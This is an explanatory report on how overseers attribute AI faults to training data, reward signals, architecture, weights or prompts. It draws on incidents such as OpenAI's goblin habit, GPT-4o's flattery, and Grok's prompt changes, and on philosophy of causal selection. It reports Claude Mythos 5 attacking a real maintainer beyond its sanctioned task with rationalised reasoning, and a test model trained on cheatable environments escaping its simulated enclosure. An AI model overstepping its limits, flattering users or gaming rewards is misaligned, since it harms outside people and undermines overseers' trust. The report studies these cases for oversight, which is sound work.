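# Which components of a learned system deserve the closest oversight: data, reward signals, architecture or prompts

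## The components of a learned system and what oversight of them involves

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Such a model's behaviour depends on its architecture, its training data, the reward signals that scored its outputs during training, the weights that training produced, and the prompt it receives in use.

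Overseeing a learned system means checking these components and their effects to find faults, trace them to their source and correct them. The developer does most of this work, and regulators, hired testers and academic researchers do some. Nobody has the staff or the access to study every component equally, so overseers give one component more of their limited time, access and tools than the rest. This practice is called privileged oversight in this report. People disagree about which component should get it, partly because they want different things from oversight.

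### One model from design to use

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published almost everything about the models. Few developers do this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes their entire development.

Work on Olmo 3 began with an architecture, the fixed design of the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. Olmo 3 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers contain attention, an operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. In three of every four layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, while in the fourth it covers the whole text. A fact 6,000 tokens back can therefore reach the current token directly only in every fourth layer. Architecture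 affects behaviour by limiting what the network can compute and by making some solutions easier for training to find than others that fit the same data, a tendency researchers call inductive bias.

The weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. Pretraining runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. For this stage, Ettinger and colleagues assembled 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, then added smaller amounts of selected material and long documents. A model gets its command of language and most of its factual knowledge from pretraining. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

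Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here mostly requests paired with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused part of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for this stage, followed by 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but it turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

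In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, gives the procedure in plain terms: present a prompt, rate the responses, then update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less so. Developers often combine several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the simplest scheme the total is a weighted sum,

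R = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each c is the importance that the developer assigns to it. Adding a signal thus changes the relative pull of all the others. A reward signal also differs from a fine-tuning example in that it contains no model answer. It makes some of the system's own outputs more frequent, so its effect depends on what the system was already producing.

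Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. When the network is in use, it receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, and the user's own prompt before it replies. These prompts don't change the weights, but they affect which of the many outputs the weights make possible appears.

### Who can inspect each component

Access depends on how the developer releases the model. A fully open release such as Olmo 3 includes the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An open-weight release includes the final weights and usually little information about the data. A closed model stays on the developer's servers.

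| Component | Fully open | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Anyone | Anyone | Mostly the developer alone |
| Training data | Anyone | Mostly the developer alone | The developer |
| Reward signal | Anyone | Mostly the developer alone | The developer |
| Weights | Anyone | Anyone | The developer |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Developer and operator; sometimes the public |

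The extra access in a full release lets outsiders find out more. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes language models, used three lines of training that all start from one Olmo 3 base model. Because all three share the same architecture and pretraining data, any difference between them must come from the later training. Without the data, outsiders can misjudge even a simple result. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when test questions have leaked into a model's earlier training text, spurious rewards can raise its scores as much as true ones, and an observer who cannot search that text may credit the reward signal with the improvement.

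Developers of the large commercial models publish little about them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including separate ones for outside access to the data, a detailed account of the architecture, open weights and the system prompt. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Many of the indicators were rewritten between the two editions, which may explain some of the fall. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, so open weights did not guarantee openness about the rest of the system.

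Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the document of test results released with them, describes the training data in one paragraph. It lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for the next version. Outside testers get more information, because Anthropic has them try versions with and without the training against harmful answers. They can compare the outputs, but they don't see the data that accounts for the difference.

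System prompts become public more easily. Anyone could read GPT-5.5's system prompt in OpenAI's coding tool once the company published the tool's code, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. But users of a closed model cannot be sure that they know the whole prompt, or even that they are getting the standard weights. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Fable 5, describes a limit that Anthropic originally built into the model and has since modified. For requests about building highly capable AI, the system could make its help worse by altering the prompt, the network's internal activity or some of the weights, without notifying the user.

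### Why overseers have to ration

The problem would remain even with full access, because the components differ so much in size. At 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, one person reading nonstop would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text. Spending a minute on each of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples would take 35,000 hours, or about seventeen working years. The preference pairs would take a little over one working year, and a system prompt an afternoon at most. Nobody can read the weights this way, because a single weight means nothing by itself.

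Experiments are expensive too. The first 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train, 47 of them for pretraining, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. Measuring directly what one body of text contributed would mean repeating most of that run without it. Ettinger and colleagues tested their data choices on much smaller models instead, but they note that small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code, so a change in the data can matter at full size without showing up in the trial. Testing the finished weights is quicker, but the team still spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results after 36 hours of fine-tuning runs.

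Developers openly ration oversight. According to Anthropic's system card, the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. These trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Skipping them is a sensible way to save effort as long as the company's guess about the results is right.

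### A behaviour is a contrast

Identifying the component responsible for a behaviour requires first saying exactly what the behaviour is, which a bare description often fails to do. The philosopher Khalifa gives the example of a pupil, Jane, who did well in chemistry. Explaining why she did well rather than John calls for a very different answer from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology, because the first question compares two pupils and the second compares Jane's results in two subjects.

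Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. It may have praised the plan rather than criticised it because a reward signal favoured agreeable replies. If it criticised an equally weak plan an hour earlier, the weights were the same both times, so the difference must come from the prompts or from the random draw by which chatbots usually pick each token. If last month's version criticised the same plan in response to the same prompt, the difference comes from whatever the developer changed between versions. Pretraining is the obvious place to look for why the praise came out as fluent English rather than gibberish.

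So a behaviour, for the purposes of oversight, is a contrast: this output and not that one. Whatever the two sides have in common drops out of the answer. Some philosophers doubt that every explanation needs a contrast, but overseers can leave that dispute alone, because naming the alternative removes an ambiguity either way. Two people who blame different components may simply have asked different questions. (Why people call one factor "the cause" when several were necessary is a further problem, known as causal selection.)

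### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Explaining a behaviour means saying what made the system produce the output it did rather than the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* recounts how philosophers of science distinguish this from "mere description". A count of how often a chatbot flatters its users, for example, is a description. Predicting a behaviour means saying in advance what the system will do with a given range of inputs. Controlling it means changing what the system does.

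In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI had not predicted this. The results of tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model, but no launch test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

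OpenAI later gave a tentative explanation. Several changes had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI acted to limit the harm before it had explained the cause. Late on the Sunday after the launch, it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model. OpenAI did not list the system prompt among the causes, but it was the component the company could change that night.

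### What fixed weights screen off

There is a short argument for studying the weights before anything else. Training data and reward signals act on a model only by changing its weights. Once training ends, the text and the scores are no longer part of the system, and the numbers remain. For anyone who knows the weights and the prompt, then, the training history adds nothing to a prediction of the output. Write Y for the output, W for the weights together with the architecture they sit in, X for everything in the prompt, and H for the training history. Then

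P(Y | W, X, H) = P(Y | W, X).

Two models with the same architecture and weights will give any reply to a given prompt with the same probability, however each model got those weights. Philosophers and statisticians say that the weights and the prompt *screen off* the model's training history from its reply.

The equation holds only if W and X cover everything that affects the output when the model runs. A product that looks up stored training documents while answering gives the data a second route to the output, unless X includes those documents. Safeguards can also change the output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports that in the apps for the earlier Fable 5, a request that set off a safety classifier (a separate program that flags risky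 requests) went to an older Claude model instead. Knowing the weights of Fable 5 would not have been enough to predict that reply.

More seriously, the argument assumes that overseers have complete knowledge of the weights in a form they can use. They have only a partial summary, S, which consists of scores on some tests and perhaps measurements of some parts of the network, such as a neuron or a layer. In general, P(Y | S, X, H) differs from P(Y | S, X), so the history H can still improve the prediction. OpenAI had every weight of the updated GPT-4o and could run the model on any prompt, but its tests still missed the flattery. Knowing that user ratings had entered the reward was a reason to test for flattery that the test scores did not provide.

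Even someone who knew all of a model's weights would not know from them why training produced those weights. If one version flatters users and the previous one did not, pointing out that their weights differ barely helps to explain the change. Knowing the weights would also not settle how to train the next model, because its developer has to choose data and reward signals before the new weights exist. If a bad reward signal stays in the training recipe, it can produce the same fault again in a model with quite different weights. The screening-off argument favours examining the weights to predict the behaviour of one finished model, but there is still a strong case for examining the training history to explain that behaviour or to train the next model.

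### Criteria for choosing a component

Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed several reasons to study one component first. Some of these reasons draw on attribution scores, which measure how much an input, a training example or an internal part of the system contributed to an output.

- Causal selection: whether there is good reason to call this component the cause and the others background conditions.
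- Specificity: how finely changes in the component map onto different behaviours.
- Stability: how widely its effect continues to hold when background conditions change.
- Proportionality: whether a description of the cause has the detail that makes a difference to the behaviour, and no more.
- Variance share: what fraction of the variation in a measured behaviour goes with variation in the component.
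- Visibility of faults: whether a person who inspects the component would see what is wrong.
- Power to change the behaviour: whether altering the component corrects the fault, and at what cost.

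## Incidents in which developers named a responsible component

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, its developer sometimes publishes an explanation that names the component at fault. These explanations are valuable because the developer can see data and reward signals that outsiders can't. But developers often write them within days, under pressure, and outsiders can rarely check them.

Developers in these incidents relied on two kinds of evidence, interventions and correlations. In an intervention, the developer changes one component, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the behaviour changes. A correlation is weaker evidence because the developer only notices that the behaviour occurs more often alongside some component, and something else may account for both.

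### OpenAI's goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company traced this habit back through training.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, and a rare word can still be rare after an increase of that size.

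With GPT-5.4, a few months later, there was an even bigger rise, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives

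(66.7 ÷ 2.5) / (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78,

so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without Nerdy.

The rise from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect its training for these personalities, which included a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to collect outputs the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs within a task was a good precaution, because a task about a fantasy game could otherwise account for both the goblins and the high scores. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in general, and the reward may have been scoring the playfulness, but either way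 training made goblins more likely.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt, and the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per thousand replies with the prompt, they rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other replies.

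Fine-tuning could then make the habit stronger. OpenAI reuses some outputs from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. If a reward makes a habit more common, more of those examples contain it, and training on them makes it more common still. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found a suspicious number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

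OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality in public use. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which rules out mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that removes it for users who want the goblin mentions back.

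### Three candidates for the cause

OpenAI treated the reward signal as the root cause. The prompt and the fine-tuning data could also be considered root causes, because each explains a different contrast.

| Contrast | Component that differs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy replies rather than other replies from the same model | System prompt | Far more mentions with the prompt; a fall after OpenAI retired it |
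| A model late in training rather than earlier | Reward signal | Higher scores for creature words in most datasets |
| GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.4, both without Nerdy | Fine-tuning data, perhaps with the reward signal | Many creature words in the fine-tuning examples |

Only the claim about the prompt is supported by a reported intervention. The 78-fold difference alone could be misleading, since people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. But those people presumably kept asking the same questions after mid-March, and mentions of goblins still declined. This before-and-after comparison is decent evidence but not proof, because no group of users kept the prompt.

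The main evidence that the reward signal was responsible is the audit of scores. OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how much of the growth depended on it. The reward also can't explain why the model first mentioned goblins. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes, so something in its earlier training must have made goblins an available way of sounding nerdy.

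Finding goblins in the fine-tuning examples does not show how much those examples contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy reward still in place. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, a goblin-free successor would not show which change had worked.

Even so, OpenAI's decision to name the reward signal seems reasonable. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt mention no creatures, and the fine-tuning data probably contained so many partly because the reward had favoured them. The reward signal therefore helps to explain why the prompt and the fine-tuning data produced goblins.

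### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had also blamed reward signals for the flattery that followed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, on much weaker evidence. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer post-mortem later the same week, OpenAI theorized that the main reward had been weakened, but called this an early assessment.

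Besides the new reward signal, the update included changes to memory (information that ChatGPT keeps about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the flattery. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Users got more balanced answers again after OpenAI restored the earlier model, so the cause lay somewhere among the differences between the two versions. But the rollback undid every change at once, so it could not separate the effect of the new reward signal from the effects of the memory or the data. Separating the effects of three changes completely would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

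The individual changes had good results, but without a test for flattery, those results don't rule out that a single change caused the harm. The new reward signal might have been enough by itself. It is the most plausible cause, since users sometimes give better ratings to agreeable answers, but OpenAI inferred its role without isolating its effect.

The overnight edit to the system prompt helped even though the prompt was not among OpenAI's suspects, so a prompt patch that works is poor evidence that the prompt caused the problem. (Whether such a patch is a good remedy is a separate question.)

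### Grok's system prompts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee had bypassed code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. The company did not publish the altered wording or name the employee. Grok generated replies saying that its prompt instructed it to accept a "white genocide" as real, but chatbots often invent such details.

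Grok appeared normal by the day after the May incident. This fits a change to the prompt, which takes minutes to reverse, but a change to the weights could also have been reversed in that time, since OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The public therefore has to rely on xAI's word that the prompt was responsible.

xAI gave more detail in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's first explanation was that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then traced the fault to an update that it had made late on 7 July to code that ran before the language model. The update stayed active for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that it put an outdated instruction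 into the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations, which here means removing instructions to see what changes. It published no figures from these tests.

According to xAI, the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If the weights were the same on both days, that reasonably explains why Grok behaved worse on 8 July than on 6 July, but it does not show that the weights played no part. A model with different training might have refused to copy the tone of a Nazi post. Giving the same instructions to several models would be an easy way to find out.

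A week later, xAI published another explanation, this time of its new model Grok 4's behavior (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI said that when users asked for Grok 4's surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The Decoder (2025) reported that users' tests suggested it did this often on sensitive subjects, though it had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

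xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis, and also said that "a fix to the underlying model" was on its way. So although it reached for the prompt first again, it apparently thought that the weights needed correcting too. The search results mattered as well. They entered the model's input while it was answering, and nobody at xAI had written them.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

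Investigators of an incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went further by replaying the scenario with parts of it changed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had real internet access and attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The other 34 runs used the same model, so the weights alone don't explain why only some runs went wrong.

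AISI's early explanations concerned the test itself. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers had also assumed that a model with alignment training (training to act as its developers intend) did not need an instruction against manipulating people. Mythos 5 may also have honestly mistaken the maintainer for a simulated character, as it described them in its reasoning. In August, UK AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

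Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the attack was an honest mistake. During a long task, the software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, which becomes part of the prompt. AISI took such a summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. AISI ran Mythos 5 from that point 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that it could do no harm.

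The clarifications did not change the attack rate, and even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every run. But after about four clarifications, most of its answers to direct questions were that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. This is strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation, at least as a full account, because better information should have reduced the attacks if a mistaken belief had caused them. Anthropic had got a similar result in September when it edited the record of a separate incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions.

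Telling the model not to attack had much more effect than the 16 clarifications alone. When AISI added this instruction to the clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress those three failures, since the model had been plainly ordered not to attack. But the other 22 runs suggest that the lack of such an instruction was one of the causes, as AISI's testers had suspected. The clarifications did not address the testers' other suspicion, that an exercise with no apparent solution had pushed the model to look outside it.

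To see how much depended on the model, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. All the models faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference must come from their design and training.

It is much less clear which part of the training was responsible. AISI hypothesises that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let it continue. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as treating a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5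 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this evidence "relatively indirect" because AISI had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed reinforcement learning environments (tasks with rules for scoring them), where the model could earn reward by cheating. Anthropic then put the model through simulations based partly on the AISI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

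The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they produced it in Mythos 5. Anthropic had been trying to keep such environments out of training. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for various problems, but it admits some flawed ones still got through. It thinks they at least partly explain the incidents but does not consider them the sole cause. The experiment also does not separate the effects of data from those of reward signals, because each environment contains both a task and a scoring rule.

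The improvement in later models would be useful evidence if better training had caused it, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated scenarios, and newer Claude models did so far more often. The newer models may have behaved better because they suspected a test, and AISI could not tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

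## Why one cause is singled out when several are necessary

OpenAI called a reward signal the root cause of its models' goblins, although the prompt and the fine-tuning data also helped produce them. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for picking out one of several necessary factors as the cause of an event and treating the rest as background. If someone drops a lit match on dry leaves and a fire starts, most people say that the match caused it, even though the fire also needed the leaves. *What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward, 2026) uses dry leaves instead of the traditional example of oxygen, because people in one experiment did not count a factor as a cause at all if it was always present.

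The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for singling out one cause. In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he considers a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, but he might have survived it with a stronger constitution. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions. He observed that people often name the condition that came last, but not consistently. They may say that a stone sinks because the earth attracts it or because it is denser than water, depending on what they want to stress. Mill called these choices "capricious". By his standard, naming the reward signal as the cause of the goblins is convenient but leaves out most of the cause.

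### The parity argument

Critics of gene-centred biology later built an argument on Mill's point. Applied to a learned system, it runs as follows:

1. Every component is necessary for the behaviour. Without the data, the reward signal, the architecture, the weights or the prompt, the behaviour would not occur.
2. Being necessary does not come in kinds, so no necessary component is more of a cause than another.
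3. Therefore no component is privileged.

The original argument came from Developmental Systems Theory, a loose family of views about how organisms grow. Its supporters objected to the idea that genes are a program and the rest of the cell merely runs it. They pointed out that a dividing cell also passes on chemical marks on its DNA, internal structures and chemical gradients (Weber 2017, *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*). Lisa Gannett went further and argued that people single out genes as causes only because of practical interests. These interests include the professional stake molecular geneticists have in genes (Stegmann 2012, *Varieties of Parity*). A researcher who has spent years building tools to examine weights has a similar stake in weights.

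The claim that every component is necessary is weaker for AI than for organisms. GPT-5.5, for example, mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy prompt. A model can write fluent English after pretraining, before any reward signal has scored its output. If biased fine-tuning data and a biased reward signal would each have been enough to make a model flatter its users, neither was necessary. "Necessary" is also ambiguous, because a chatbot needs some architecture to reply at all but may not need its particular architecture to flatter rather than criticise.

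Components that are all necessary can still do very different things. Stegmann's example is the copying of DNA. An enzyme joins the building blocks of the new strand, while the old strand serves as a template for their order. The cell needs both, but the order depends only on the template. Most supporters of Developmental Systems Theory accept such differences but deny that these differences make one factor a cause and the other a mere condition.

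Even if Mill was right that no single necessary condition has a special claim to be called the cause, some causes may deserve more study than others. Some biologists and philosophers accept parity between genes and other causes but still defend the focus on genes as a productive way to do research. Similarly, overseers have a good reason to start with a system prompt, because it is much quicker to read than the pretraining text. Starting there saves effort, but that doesn't show that the prompt matters more.

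### Causes that vary and causes that only could

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) set out to show that genes really do differ from the other factors, regardless of what biologists find convenient. He distinguishes potential from actual difference makers. A potential difference maker is anything that, if changed, would change the effect. An actual difference maker also varies in the population under study, and its variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect.

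In Waters's example, some fruit flies in a laboratory population have red eyes and others have purple. Many genes and proteins could affect eye colour, but these flies differ in only one relevant gene. That gene is the actual difference maker, regardless of the geneticist's interests.

Weber gives the definition in full. X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if

- X causes Y, in the sense that intervening on X would change Y;
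- Y actually varies in the population;
- the relation between X and Y holds across the values that other variables actually take there;
- variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y.

X fully accounts for the differences in Y only if individuals with the same X have the same Y and giving everyone the same X would remove those differences. There must also be no other variable that would change Y if set to a value already found in the population. A factor that accounts for only part of the variation is *an* actual difference maker.

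Suppose a developer trains 20 models with the same architecture, reward signals and prompts but different fine-tuning data, and only some of them flatter users. The differences in data could explain why. The architecture is a potential difference maker, because changing it might have changed the flattery, but it can't explain differences between models that share it. The data may still not be *the* actual difference maker, because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that could also affect flattery. If two models trained on the same data flatter at different rates, the data accounts for only part of the variation.

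Which cause is singled out depends on the population used for comparison. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, imagines placing the same red-eyed fly among flies with identical genes that grew up at different temperatures. If temperature affects eye colour, it becomes the actual difference maker, although the fly hasn't changed. Similarly, the actual difference maker for one model's flattery could be its data when the model is compared with the other 19, and its architecture when it is compared with models of other designs trained on the same text.

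Waters replies that people's interests determine which effect they study, but not what causes it. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, thinks interests play a larger role than this. Removing a certain protein might also change a fly's eye colour, but no fly in the experiment lacked it. Whoever chose the population therefore chose which causes could vary, as well as which effect to study. Northcott seems to be right, but the objection matters little for oversight because overseers can state which models, versions or prompts they are comparing.

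A more serious difficulty is that a cause is sometimes singled out when nothing varies. In 1961 Nirenberg and Matthaei added an artificial RNA of one repeated unit to a cell extract and got a protein chain of one repeated amino acid. Neither the RNA nor the product varied in that trial, yet they concluded that the RNA had served as the template. Their comparison with other RNAs, which produced no protein chain, might explain that conclusion. But Stegmann points out that they also credited the template in trials where they kept the RNA the same and varied the amino acids, which made the amino acid the actual difference maker.

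For AI, this matters most when every model has the same fault. If all the models in a comparison invent facts at the same rate, there is no variation to explain and so no actual difference maker. Most current language models are transformers, so comparisons between them reveal little about the effect of architecture. A component that nobody has varied could still have the most powerful effect. Weber's remedy in biology is to count changes that normal biological processes could produce, even if they are absent from the population. Overseers could likewise consider changes that developers could ordinarily make, including removing a reward signal that every version so far has shared.

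### How much an explanation should leave out

Franklin-Hall selects causes without relying on a population. On her account, the best explanations assert little but cite causes that make the event very stable, meaning that those causes would have robustly brought it about. An explanation asserts more when it rules out more ways the world might be. Background conditions and tiny physical details are both left out because they add too much to what the explanation asserts for the stability they provide.

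Franklin-Hall's account suits learned systems well. Listing all 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model would rule out practically every other model, but only by including an enormous amount of detail. "A reward signal favoured agreeable replies" is a much weaker claim that still makes flattery likely across many prompts. But Franklin-Hall accepts that several explanations of one event can be equally economical, from weak claims that explain little to stronger ones that explain more. Her account therefore won't always pick out a single component, and Weber argues that it doesn't defeat the parity argument in biology either.

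Another proposal, by Lauren Ross, is that scientists' interests set the aim, such as controlling a disease, and the facts then determine which cause best serves it. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that interests and facts are harder to separate, because scientists choose their aims partly according to the causes their methods can already find. Genetics has excellent tools, so biologists tend to ask questions they can answer by studying genes. Outside researchers who study open-weight models have a similar reason to ask questions about weights rather than data.

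The same paper warns philosophers against learning about causal selection only from successful explanations, which are a biased sample. Developers' incident reports probably have the same bias, because a company may be more likely to publish a report when it has traced a fault to one component than when it has found many small causes or none.

### What the word "cause" is for

In experiments, people single out causes in regular patterns, which counts against Mill's claim that the choice is capricious. Woodward describes two of these patterns. When an effect needs two causes together, people favour the less common one, as with the match and the leaves. When either cause would have been enough alone, they favour the more common one.

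Icard and colleagues proposed a measure that fits both patterns. It adds how necessary a cause is, multiplied by the probability that the cause is absent, to how sufficient it is, multiplied by the probability that it is present. A fire that needs both a match, C, and dry leaves, A, never starts without the match, so the match's necessity is 1. The match is sufficient whenever the leaves are dry, so its sufficiency is P(A). Its strength is therefore

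1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

If a fire needs both a lit match, present 5% of the time, and dry leaves, present 80% of the time, the match scores 0.99 and the leaves score 0.24. When either cause is enough alone, the measure reduces to P(C), the probability of the cause, so the more common cause scores higher.

People are also more likely to single out a cause if it breaks a rule, just as they are if it is rare. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Bebb and Beebee, 2024) recounts an experiment in which 18 students read about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department allows assistants to take pens but forbids professors to do so. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had. Many later studies have found the same effect.

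This looks awkward for anyone who thinks causation is part of the natural world, since changing an office rule would apparently change what caused the shortage. Bebb and Beebee consider two ways out. The students may have made a mistake, or they may have been picking the cause most worth mentioning without denying that the other was also a cause. Woodward answers that people make several kinds of causal judgement for different purposes. How often people take a poison doesn't affect how likely it is to kill someone who takes it, but such frequencies do affect which cause people single out.

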